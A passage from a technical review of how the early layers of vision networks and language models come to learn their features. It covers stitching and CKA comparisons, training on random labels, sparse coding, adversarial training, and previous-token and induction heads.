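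These results all come from small networks, mostly trained on images 32 pixels wide. When Harris and colleagues used ImageNet photographs at 128 by 128 pixels, a clear division between layers appeared only partially, and only with the tightest bottlenecks. Those networks classified 5% to 20% of images correctly, so they may have been too weak to be informative. With photographs of six kinds of scene, where accuracy reached 80%, bottleneck width affected the layers after the retina only when the retina's output had a single channel. These results don't show that adding layers to a modern hundred-layer network would noticeably change its first layer.

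### The comparison with animal retinas

Both Lindsey and colleagues and Slapik relate the effect of depth to differences between species. On this view, a small brain needs a retina that extracts features, while a large brain does better with one that transmits the scene. The most common output cell in a mouse's retina, at 13% of the total, is a nonlinear detector that probably warns of predators overhead. In primates, midget cells, which respond almost linearly to small spots, make up about half of the retina's output cells and more than 95% of those in the central retina. Primates also have far more cortex to process what the retina sends.

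The networks make it plausible that depth caused the difference between mice and monkeys, but they don't test it. Species also differ in habitat, prey and predators. Slapik argues that artificial networks avoid this problem because everything except depth can stay the same, but this shows only that depth can have such an effect. Large animals have nonlinear retinal cells too, such as the parasol cells of primates. Most known feature detectors in retinas respond to movement, which networks trained on still photographs can't learn to detect. Lindsey and colleagues suggest recording complete populations of retinal output cells in several species while the animals view the same natural scenes, which would show whether the proportion of linear cells rises with the brain's resources.

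## Experiments that change the labels, the loss or the task

The experiments with shallow and deep networks changed the layers above an early layer and kept the task the same. Researchers can instead keep the architecture and the images fixed, change the labels, the loss or the task, and compare the early layers of the resulting networks. If early features depend on the objective, those layers should differ. If the layers are the same, the images and the architecture may determine the features regardless of the objective, or the same features may be useful for both objectives.

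### Comparing layers in different networks

Matching neurons one by one rarely works, because two networks can carry the same information in differently mixed neurons. A common measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers instead. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, give it as

CKA = ‖cov(A, B)‖² / (‖cov(A, A)‖ · ‖cov(B, B)‖)

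where *A* and *B* are the two layers' activity on the same images. Each cov is a table of covariances between neurons, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Two layers can have a high score even when they carry different features. Suppose each layer carries overall brightness with a variance of 9 and one other feature with a variance of 1. The other feature is an edge in the first layer and a colour contrast in the second, and none of the features correlate. The numerator is 9² = 81 and the denominator is 9² + 1² = 82, so the score is 0.99, although the layers have only brightness in common. Early layers are vulnerable to this problem because coarse patterns dominate photographs.

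CKA also stays the same when a rotation mixes a layer's neurons, so it can't show whether each neuron responds most strongly to a single angle. The score can also be too low. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding a thousand neurons that output only noise to a layer lowers it without removing anything a later layer could use.

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's features. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a small linear layer, and trained only that layer. The stitching penalty is the increase in error over the unmodified second network. The stitching layer has to be weak, or it could learn the task itself. For convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues used one that combines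 the filters' outputs within each position but not across positions.

A transfer test is more practical. Researchers reuse layers trained on one task in a network for a second task, then measure how fast or how well the network learns the second task. Yosinski and colleagues did this by freezing a first layer and training new layers on top.

### Labels that carry no information

An extreme change of objective is to give every image a random label. A large network can still memorise these labels, but no feature of the images predicts them. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) studied what the first layer learns from such labels in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*

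Their main result is a proof that the trained first-layer weights, averaged over many runs, vary along the same components as the image patches. These are the components that Chowers and Weiss used for their energy profiles. The proof assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and that the initial weights favour no direction.

The proof relies on symmetry. If the sign of one component is reversed in every input, the Gaussian inputs are exactly as likely as before, the random labels don't depend on the change, and the initial weights are equally likely to point either way. Training must therefore produce weights with that component reversed just as often as without. Any correlation between this component of the weights and another would change sign under the reversal, so it must be zero.

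This argument holds for any number of later layers, whatever their width, and for any learning rate or number of classes. The later layers can affect how strongly the first layer responds to each component, but not which components organise its weights. The structure in the first layer therefore doesn't come from any useful information in the error signal.

Real labels are not independent of the images, so the proof doesn't cover them. But the label is only weakly related to any 3×3-pixel patch, and Maennel and colleagues found close alignment throughout training on CIFAR-10 with both real and random labels.

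Maennel and colleagues also plotted the filters' sensitivity to each component against that component's strength in the data. In every experiment the curve rose, fell, or rose and then fell, and on CIFAR-10 it had a similar shape for real and random labels. They had no formula for the curve, but the formula Chowers and Weiss later derived for a much simpler network gives a curve of the same shape.

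Like the energy profiles, this result describes the whole layer. Maennel and colleagues note that the alignment isn't obvious from individual filters.

### When random labels help a later task

Maennel and colleagues also tested whether features learned from random labels help a network learn new data. They trained a VGG16 network on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on 25,000 different images. Before the second stage, they scaled the weights back to their original size, because larger weights alone can speed up learning. With some settings, the network learned the second set faster than a newly initialized one did, whether the new labels were real or random. With a different initial weight scale and number of random classes, it learned more slowly. In both cases, its final accuracy on real test images was lower than that of a network trained from scratch.

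One experiment tested the source of the faster learning by replacing the trained filters in a small network, which had one convolutional layer, with random filters drawn from a distribution with the same covariance. The random filters recovered almost the whole gain, so the speedup came mostly from the filters' overall statistics, and their particular shapes mattered very little.

They could even skip the random-label training. For a network with three convolutional layers, they computed the first layer's starting weights from the components of the images, passed the images through that layer, and repeated the calculation for each subsequent layer. After 100 training steps on real labels, test accuracy was 31% with ordinary starting weights, 33% with the first layer set this way, 37% with two layers and 40% with three. Copying three layers from a network trained on random labels worked about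 as well. After 1,000 steps, the advantage had shrunk to three percentage points.

The harm came mainly from the later layers. As the network memorised its random labels, many neurons there began responding to only a few images, and when the task changed, some stopped responding at all. A rectified neuron that outputs zero for every image has zero gradient, so it stops updating. Widening the network reduced the harm, presumably because enough working neurons remained.

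Bansal and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with labels that only distinguished animals from objects, or with 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels randomized. They then stitched the early layers of each network to the later layers of a network trained on the correct labels. Up to about halfway through the network, the stitched layers worked as well as those they replaced, except when all the labels were random. Some connection between images and labels therefore seems to improve these layers, although a weak one is enough.

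### Nine loss functions

A smaller change is to keep the labels and alter only how the loss penalises mistakes. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine objectives. These included softmax cross-entropy (the usual loss, which penalises low probability on the correct label), squared error, and label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the wrong labels.

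The researchers used CKA to compare 18 networks, two for each objective. Corresponding layers were highly similar through most of the network regardless of the loss, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third, from about the thirteenth residual block. The share of active neurons was also broadly similar across losses in the first three of the network's four stages. In the layer just below the output, however, 92.8% of activations were non-zero with the usual loss, compared with fewer than 25% with squared error and two of the other objectives.

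Those differences in the late layers had a large effect when the features were reused without retraining. Kornblith and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last features to recognise car models. Its accuracy was 60.3% with features from the usual loss and 15.3% with features from squared error. When they instead retrained each whole network on the cars, accuracy was 91.3% and 91.4%, respectively.

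The recovery after retraining is only indirect evidence about early layers, since retraining can change every layer. The CKA scores are more direct, but they could miss a low-variance difference like the one in the example above. Also, all nine objectives train the network to predict the same thousand labels, so any edge or texture that lowers one of the losses will probably lower the others. The results therefore show that early layers are insensitive to the form of the loss, which is a much weaker claim than insensitivity to the task.

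### Training with and without labels

Self-supervised training is a larger change because it replaces the labels with a task built from the images themselves. SimCLR, a widely used method, trains the network to match two randomly altered copies of the same photograph among copies of other photographs. Its loss has the same form as the one in Greedy InfoMax but applies at the output.

Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, compared ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and with ordinary classification. They compared both what each residual block added to its input and the resulting sum. In the first layers, both were similar across the two training methods, which they suggest may reflect shared simple features such as Gabor filters. In later layers the additions differed considerably, but the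 sums stayed similar until the final group of blocks, where they diverged quickly.

Oddly, dissimilar additions give similar totals, which Grigg and colleagues take to mean that the two objectives reach similar features by different routes. Part of the similarity might also come from the shortcuts, which carry the early layers' activity upwards largely unchanged, so a later total can match partly because it still contains the early features. Besides having a different objective, the SimCLR networks saw more heavily altered images than the classifiers and trained for 1,300 passes rather than 300. These differences would tend to make the early layers less alike, so they don't weaken the finding that those layers matched.

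*Assessing the State of Self-Supervised Human Activity Recognition using Wearables* (2022) reports that networks trained on data from wearable sensors, like those trained on photographs, had similar early layers with and without labels, but different later layers.

Networks trained with different objectives look more similar when compared by stitching than by CKA. Bansal and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with SimCLR and two other self-supervised methods, and joined their lower layers to a network trained with labels. At every depth, the stitched network lost at most about five percentage points of accuracy. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, the loss never exceeded three points, although CKA between the same networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. The measures can disagree because all differences between features affect CKA, including those a stitching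 layer can ignore because they don't matter for the labels. CKA results also vary between studies. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) reports high scores between self-supervised methods, and contrasts them with low scores that Gwilliam and Shrivastava had published that year.

### Stitching networks trained on objects and scenes

Lenc and Vedaldi's original experiment changed both the training images and the task. They took the first layers of three networks, one trained on ImageNet, one on photographs of places and one on both, and joined each set to the later layers of AlexNet. The table gives the share of ImageNet images that each combined network got wrong, compared with 43% for unmodified AlexNet.

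| Convolutional layers replaced | From an ImageNet network | From a network trained on both | From a places network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 1–2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 1–3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 1–4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 1–5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The first column is the right baseline because joining any two networks adds some error. Compared with it, training on places added no error at the first layer, one point at the second, and four, eight and fifteen points at the next three. Without a trained stitching layer, the error was above 99%, so the features were arranged differently in the two networks even where they carried equivalent information.

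Another experiment by Bansal and colleagues makes low penalties less impressive, especially for the first layers. They stitched in the lower layers of an untrained network. The penalty was high, but it was smaller when they replaced only a few layers. A first layer therefore doesn't have to be very good to pass the test.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) used a stitching layer to join layers from different depths. In small ResNets, a late layer of one network could replace a much earlier layer of another and still give high accuracy. A layer that detects parts of objects presumably computes different features from one near the input. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the stitching layer gives the layers above it an input unlike the one they normally receive, but which happens to produce the right answers.

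The stitching results show that the first layers keep much the same information about the image, but finding the shapes of the filters still requires looking at the weights. A linear stitching layer can unmix early features, just as a later layer can in a linear network, so a first layer of scrambled edge filters could pass the stitching test as easily as one with a separate filter for each angle.

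### A shortcut in the colour fringes

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) accidentally found the clearest sign that an unusual objective can make a network use an unusual low-level cue. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, they trained a network on pairs of patches from the same photograph to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second came from. They expected this to require recognising objects, since it is easy to place an ear relative to an eye once you know that both belong to a cat.

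To block easier solutions, they left a gap of 48 pixels between the 96-pixel-wide patches, so that textures would not continue from one to the next, and shifted each patch at random by up to seven pixels to break up long lines. The network still found another solution, because camera lenses focus different colours slightly differently. In some cameras the green part of the picture is slightly smaller than the red and blue parts, which produces a fringe of green and magenta. The fringe depends on where in the frame a patch lies, so a network that can detect it can locate both patches and compare their positions without recognising anything in them.

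To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict a patch's absolute position. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the contrast between green and magenta from every pixel. If *a* = (−1, 2, −1) is that contrast in red, green and blue, the corrected colour is

p − a · (a · p) / 6

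Pure green, (0, 1, 0), becomes the grey (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and magenta, (1, 0, 1), becomes a lighter grey. The error rose to 0.321, which is still better than guessing the centre, so either some of the fringe remained or the network had other clues to position.

Another remedy was to replace two of the three colour channels with noise. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) describes a gentler one, which blurs the colour but not the brightness. This removes the fringe but keeps larger patterns of colour.

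A first-layer filter could detect a colour offset of this kind, but the offset is of little use to a classifier because an object's class doesn't depend on where it appears in the frame. The experiments measured what the network could predict but didn't examine its filters. Ordinary colour-contrast filters might already pick up the fringe well enough for later layers to interpret. The result shows that the objective changed which low-level information the network used, and it is reasonable to guess that the first layer changed too.

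### Filters that withstand small perturbations

Adversarial training provides the missing evidence about filters. Ordinary classifiers can fail on images in which every pixel has been changed by an amount too small to notice but chosen to raise the loss. Adversarial training adds these altered images to the training set with their correct labels, so the network is trained to classify them correctly.

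Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, collected 71 public networks trained to resist these attacks and compared their three-by-three filters with those of normally trained networks of the same architectures. The difference was fairly small through most of the network and grew towards the end, as one might expect from the experiments with loss functions. The first layer also differed greatly, but that difference vanished when the comparison included filters from the second layer as well.

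The normal networks had the usual variety of first-layer filters. In almost all the robust ones, many filters were weighted sums of the colours at a single pixel, with no sensitivity to edges. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that rectification turns these filters into thresholds. For example, if a filter subtracts 0.5 from a pixel's brightness and rectifies the result, a pixel with a brightness of 0.3 gives zero, and still does if an attack moves it to 0.27 or 0.33. In one robust network, activity maps showed that some of these filters did remove the perturbation from whole regions of the picture, such as the cat or the background.

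Edge filters might be a liability here, as a rough calculation shows. The attacks on CIFAR images can change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. The nine-weight edge filter from the start of this report has six weights of 1 or −1, so an attacker can shift its response by up to 6 × 8/255, or about 0.19. A real edge with a contrast of 6% produces a response of the same size, so the filter's response to faint edges is unreliable under attack.

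The first-layer result comes only from the CIFAR datasets, because Gavrikov and Keuper excluded the first layers of the ImageNet networks, which have larger filters. They expect a similar effect on ImageNet. In the layers they could compare, though, the difference between robust and normal filters shrank from 0.55 on CIFAR-10 to 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on ImageNet, where 0 means identical distributions. They suspect that the smaller size and weaker robustness of the ImageNet networks partly explain this.

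A milder intervention is to make colour unreliable by randomly shifting the colours of the training images. Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that a single first-layer neuron can't detect an edge in all possible colours, for the same reason that it can't detect an edge regardless of which side is dark, but that a second-layer neuron can. They tested how well the best second-layer neurons distinguished edges of random colours from noise, where guessing gives 50%. Shifting the colours raised accuracy from 84.8% to 94.0% in a network trained on CIFAR-10, but only from 86.9% to 88.1% on a reduced version of ImageNet, a difference within the variation between runs.

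### When a change of objective reaches the first layers

Most of these results are consistent with the idea that early layers change when a different low-level cue becomes useful for lowering the loss, and change little when the same cues serve both objectives. Edges and colour contrasts help a network to name an object, recognise a scene or match two copies of a photograph, so the first layers trained for these tasks are nearly interchangeable. Colour fringes help only when the task depends on position in the frame. Adversarial training makes faint contrasts between neighbouring pixels unreliable, and random colour shifts make hue unreliable. The same idea is consistent with the low colour opponency that Harris and colleagues found in networks trained on house numbers.

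However, in the two cases where researchers measured a change in early neurons, both the training images and the demands on the network had changed, so the altered images may have been responsible. Doersch and colleagues left the fringes in their photographs when they found the shortcut, but they didn't measure the filters. The altered images seem unlikely to explain the effect of adversarial training, because changing each pixel's brightness by 3% barely affects the ordinary statistics of an image, and the change matters mainly because it is chosen to increase the loss. The colour shifts alter the images much more, so it is hard to tell whether the images or the new demands were responsible.

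This interpretation was also made after the results were known, and it is easy to decide in hindsight which cues two objectives share. A fairer test would predict the change in advance. If the interpretation is right, a network trained to place patches should develop more first-layer filters for green against magenta than the same network trained to classify the same photographs, and the surplus should disappear when the fringes are removed. Comparing the weights directly would matter because the fringes account for very little of the variance in a photograph, so two first layers could differ in these filters and still have a CKA score close to 1.

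Vision transformers provide a further test of this interpretation. They divide an image into patches and exchange information between distant patches from the start, so their early layers could depend on the objective in ways that small convolutional filters can't. Bansal and colleagues stitched two vision transformers together with little loss of accuracy, but the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The result therefore shows that their training was repeatable, but not how much a different objective would have changed their early layers.

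## Early features that appear without a task

Changing the labels or the loss usually changes the first layers very little. One explanation is that early features come from the images themselves, so almost any method of learning from photographs would find them. This is the strongest alternative to the explanation that early features form because later layers use them, since researchers have produced edge filters with methods that use no labels and, in some cases, no later layers.

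### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at one angle. They described each image patch *I* as a sum of patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by an activity *aᵢ*, and searched for the patterns that minimise

E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

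The first term adds up the reconstruction error over all the pixels. The second term penalises activity, where λ sets the weight of the penalty and σ is a scaling constant. The researchers tried several functions for *S*(*x*), including |*x*| and log(1 + *x*²), and got similar results. These functions penalise one large activity less than several moderate ones, so the method favours patterns that can describe each patch using only a few of them at a time.

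For each patch, the procedure first finds the activities that minimise *E*. It then changes each pattern by

Δφᵢ = η · average of aᵢ · (I − reconstruction)

so that an active pattern takes on some of what the reconstruction missed. Nothing in the procedure depends on labels or on layers above.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten whitened photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, the great majority of the patterns covered a small area and had a definite angle and scale, like the oriented edge filters in an image network. On average, the patterns were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the receptive fields of neurons in the cortex.

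### Why a penalty on activity produces edge filters

Accurate reconstruction alone doesn't produce edge filters. Principal component analysis finds the patterns that capture the most variance and so give the best reconstruction for a fixed number of patterns. When Olshausen and Field applied it to patches of natural images, most of the patterns spread across the whole patch and looked nothing like the receptive fields of cortical neurons. Noise with the same balance of coarse and fine detail produced patterns that looked the same, although it contains no edges. The method uses only how pairs of pixels vary together, and *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) argues that many important forms of image structure involve more than two pixels at a time.

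A small example shows what the penalty adds. Suppose a patch has a one in ten chance of containing a vertical edge and, independently, the same chance of containing a horizontal edge. Each edge has a strength of 1 or −1, depending on which side is dark. One code uses a separate neuron for each edge. Another uses two neurons whose activities are the sum and the difference of the first two neurons' activities, each divided by √2.

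| | One neuron per angle | Two mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Activities for a vertical edge | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Activities for a horizontal edge | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and −0.71 |
| Variance of each neuron | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Correlation between the neurons | 0 | 0 |
| Average penalty, using log(1 + a²) | 0.139 | 0.157 |

Both codes reconstruct the patch perfectly, and variances and correlations don't distinguish them. Only the penalty favours separate neurons. If the images contain edges that appear in a minority of patches, a preference for few active neurons can therefore explain why a filter settles on one angle, which several of the theories described earlier did not explain.

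The result depends on the images. If the edge strengths in the example followed independent Gaussian distributions with equal variances, the mixtures would have the same statistics as the separate neurons, so the average penalty would be the same for both. Olshausen and Field also tested artificial images built from a few active pixels, a few gratings or a few Gabor functions. In each case the method recovered these components, so it finds edges in photographs because photographs contain them.

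### Independent components and efficient coding

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, found similar filters with a different objective. They used independent component analysis, which finds filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Outputs are independent when knowing one gives no information about the others, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation. The two mixtures in the example are uncorrelated but not independent, because when one is silent the other nearly always is too. On natural scenes, some of the filters were Gabor-like, and Bell and Sejnowski (1996) reported that the filters' outputs were sparser than those of principal components or whitening filters.

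Both methods belong to a tradition that *Stimulus- and goal-oriented frameworks for understanding natural vision* traces to the neuroscientist Horace Barlow. His efficient coding hypothesis holds that a sensory system should reduce the redundancy of its input without losing information. This offers an explanation for centre-surround filters. Coarse variation dominates natural scenes, so neighbouring cells would send nearly the same signal if each responded only to local brightness. Subtracting the surrounding light removes much of this shared signal, which is a form of whitening. The hypothesis also predicts that the surround should weaken or disappear when the input is noisy, because whitening amplifies fine-grained noise too.

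### Learning from a single image

If early features reflect only the simplest patterns in photographs, a network might not need many photographs to learn them. In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) tested the extreme case by training AlexNet on one image. They replaced ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images with the same number of altered copies of that image. The alterations included crops as small as a thousandth of the image, rotations of up to 35 degrees, mirroring, and changes of colour and contrast.

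Asano and colleagues used three training methods that need no labels. DeepCluster sorts images into clusters by the network's own features and trains the network to predict each image's cluster. It produced the mostly colour-sensitive first layer described at the start of this report. RotNet trains the network to tell which way up a picture is, and BiGAN trains it alongside a network that generates images. The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on every layer to recognise ImageNet's thousand categories. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent.

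| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| DeepCluster, all of ImageNet | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| DeepCluster, one photograph | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| RotNet, all of ImageNet | 18.8 | 31.7 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
| RotNet, one photograph | 19.9 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 27.6 | 21.9 |
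| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |

The first layer learned from one photograph did slightly better than the one learned from the whole dataset with labels, and its filters were the familiar Gabor-like edge detectors and blobs of colour. At the second layer, training on one photograph did almost as well as training on a million unlabelled ones, but it was almost five points behind training with labels, and that gap grew with every later layer. On ImageNet, one photograph therefore matched training with labels only at the first layer, though on CIFAR-10 it did so at the first two. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that a single image can teach the first few layers as well as millions of labelled images can.

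The alterations to the picture were essential. In a smaller experiment tested on CIFAR-10, random first-layer weights gave 57.8% accuracy, and training on identical copies of one picture gave 57.9%. Cropping the picture at varying scales raised accuracy to 67.9%, above the 66.5% from training with labels. The crops turn one picture into a large collection of edges of different sizes and in different places. But people chose the alterations using their knowledge of how photographs vary, so the network was learning from that knowledge as well as from the picture.

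This experiment shows that a good first layer needs neither object categories nor a varied set of photographs. It does not test the influence of later layers. All three methods train the whole network jointly, so the first layer still learned from an error signal passed down through the layers above.

### Early filters that never change

If the images determine the early features, an engineer who knows the statistics of images should be able to specify those features in advance. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko, 2017) used fixed wavelets, which are short waves much like Gabor functions. The scattering transform applies wavelets at several angles and scales, takes the size of each response and averages it over a neighbourhood. It also applies a second round of wavelets to the responses before averaging. For ImageNet, the paper used three scales and eight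 angles, which gives 217 numbers for each colour at each position: one local average, 24 from the first round and 192 from the second.

A ten-layer ResNet on top of fixed wavelet features classified 68.7% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 68.9% for a fully trained 18-layer ResNet with slightly fewer weights. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where the network with fixed features reached 93.1% and the best fully trained network in the comparison reached 96.0%. The fixed features helped when data was scarce. With 500 training images, a network that used them reached 54.7%, compared with 46.5% for one that had to learn its early layers. Later hybrід designs narrowed the gap with fully trained networks, but *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) reports that it remained significant.

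In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) froze every filter wider than one pixel at its random starting weights, in all layers, and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10, some networks lost only 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, while others lost at least 16. The table lists these losses alongside those for the wavelets. It also includes a test in which Asano and colleagues froze AlexNet's first two layers and retrained the rest.

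| What stayed fixed | Rest of the network | Dataset | Points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelets at the start | 10-layer ResNet | ImageNet | 0.2 |
| Wavelets at the start | wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 |
| Two layers learned from one photograph (DeepCluster) | AlexNet | ImageNet | 6.9 |
| Wavelets in place of two layers | AlexNet | ImageNet | 10.2 |
| Two random layers | AlexNet | ImageNet | 16.8 |
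| Random filters in every layer | six networks that mix filters | ImageNet | 3.2 to 8.2 |
| Random filters in every layer | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 35.3 |

The networks that coped well with random filters have layers of one-pixel filters after the wider ones. A one-pixel filter adds up the outputs of the filters below it in learned proportions, and this has the same effect as adding up the filters themselves:

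c₁(W₁ ∗ X) + c₂(W₂ ∗ X) = (c₁W₁ + c₂W₂) ∗ X

where ∗ means sliding a filter over the image *X*. Suppose two random filters on a pair of pixels have weights (3, 1) and (1, 2). Neither detects an edge, but 0.6 times the first minus 0.8 times the second is (1, −1), which does. In ordinary networks, rectification and normalisation come between the two steps, so the equivalence is only approximate.

Gavrikov and Keuper then built networks with nothing between the random filters and the step that mixes them. With 128 times as many random filters to mix, a small ResNet reached 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above the ordinary version's 91.60%. In a variant with filters nine pixels wide, the combined first-layer filters came to resemble learned ones, though they were never as sharp. The error signal trains the mixing proportions, so these networks still learn their early filters, as mixtures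 of random ones. Their success is therefore poor evidence that early features need no training, and the heavy losses in accuracy without mixing suggest that they do need it.

### Interpretability scores for untrained networks

Random networks also raise a question about how researchers identify learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the models with random weights. Another language model described what activated each direction the autoencoders found, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted which words activated that direction in new examples.

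Trained and random models had similar scores in many settings, especially the larger models, so a readable description of a feature doesn't show that training produced it. The scores fell to near chance in a control where each word received a new random code every time it appeared. Trained and random models may score similarly because text is already sparse, in that any one word is rare. If an input is *Dz*, where few entries of *z* are active, a random layer *W* turns it into (*WD*)*z*, and the same few entries remain for an autoencoder to find. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation in toy models, and some that random networks make their input even sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

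The trained and random models did differ in how specific their features were. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each direction's activity over different words. This entropy is 0 bits if the direction responds to a single word and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models it stayed low, so most of the readable features probably detected one word or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found clear differences between trained and random models, in one-layer language models and in models of chess.

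The autoencoder can also contribute structure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but made parts of the autoencoder random, and the interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Some newer measures are better at detecting an untrained autoencoder. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scored autoencoders by matching their directions to concepts that people had labelled in images, and the scores dropped sharply for an untrained one.

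A sparse autoencoder minimises nearly the same quantity as Olshausen and Field's method, so if it were applied to a random early layer that preserves most of the image, it might well find edges that the network never learned to detect. Gorton used a sparse autoencoder to find curve detectors in InceptionV1. Running one on an untrained copy of the network would show how many of those detectors came from training.

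### What the images leave unexplained

Sparse coding has an objective but no task. Principal component analysis of similar patches yields few edge filters, so edge filters depend on both the images and an objective that favors sparse or independent activity. Olshausen and Field justify sparsity partly by arguing that a sparse code is more efficient for later stages of processing. But those stages take no part in the learning, so these edge filters can form without them.

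The images alone do not determine which filters form. Lindsey and colleagues' networks learned either centre-surround or edge filters from the same photographs, depending on the width of a layer, and adversarial training replaced many edge filters even though it made barely visible changes to the images. Turner and colleagues describe a similar effect of the task. Filters that learned to separate foreground from background lined up parallel or perpendicular to the boundaries of surfaces, while filters that learned to identify patches had less distinct preferences and looked more like those of the visual cortex.

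Similar filters may also have different causes. A classifier's loss has no penalty on activity and no reconstruction term. Rectification keeps many neurons silent, which might act like a sparsity penalty, but the filters' resemblance doesn't establish this. Following Olshausen and Field's use of artificial images, one could build images from a few gratings and a few Gabor functions, make the labels depend only on the gratings, and train a classifier. If its first layer also learned the Gabor functions, the images would be shaping it independently of the labels, as they partly do in training on random labels. If it learned only the gratings, the objective would matter more than sparse coding implies.

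The rival explanation is weakest above the first layer or two. Olshausen and Field say that their method doesn't account for the more complex responses of neurons at later stages of the visual system. Turner and colleagues report that stacked versions have produced models of the secondary visual cortex, but doubt that efficient coding explains higher areas. None of these results includes anything as specific as a high-low frequency detector. Asano and colleagues visualised neurons from a network trained on one photograph and found edges in the first layer and grids and textures such as leopard skin above it, but no detectors for objects such as dogs' faces. They show only four neurons per layer, but the linear classifiers support the same conclusion. With DeepCluster, the one-photograph network was five points behind the labelled one at the second layer and almost thirty behind at the fifth.

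## Early layers of language models

The later use of some early features is easier to identify in language models than in image classifiers, where an edge filter can help in many ways. For example, one early feature in language models is a copy of the preceding word. Researchers have traced step by step how the network later uses this copy, and have tested their findings by changing the network.

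A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each next token. A learned table turns every token into a list of numbers, its embedding. From then on the model keeps one list for each position in the text, and every layer adds its output to that list, much as a ResNet block does. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, compute three shorter lists from it at each position: a query, a key and a value. At position *t*, a head adds up the values from every position *s* up to and including *t*, each with a weight proportional to

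exp(query at t · key at s)

so it takes most from the positions whose keys match its query. Most language models also have blocks that process each position separately, but several of the studies below leave these out.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Suppose a text has "Marlow" at position 7, "Street" at position 8, and "Marlow" again at position 40. A model can predict "Street" at position 41 as follows.

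1. At position 8, a head in an early layer attends to position 7 and copies the identity of "Marlow" into the residual stream. Position 8 now holds both "Street" and "preceded by Marlow".
2. At position 40, a head in a later layer forms a query from "Marlow".
3. This later head makes its keys from the "preceded by" information, so the key at position 8 matches the query.
4. The later head attends to position 8 and copies "Street" to the output, which raises its probability.

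The early head is called a previous-token head, and the later one is called an induction head. Together they can continue any repeated sequence, even one made of random tokens. In an ordinary transformer (the type of network behind most language models), the induction head can't do this alone, because without an earlier layer the key at position 8 depends only on "Street" and its position, not on the token before it.

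Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) measured how much a second layer helps in *Birth of a Transformer*. They generated texts from the character statistics of Shakespeare, but chose a few trigger characters in each text and gave each one a random successor that always followed it in that text. When a trigger reappeared, a two-layer model predicted its successor with over 99% accuracy if the triggers were the same in every text, and 95% if they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

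### Supplying the previous token directly

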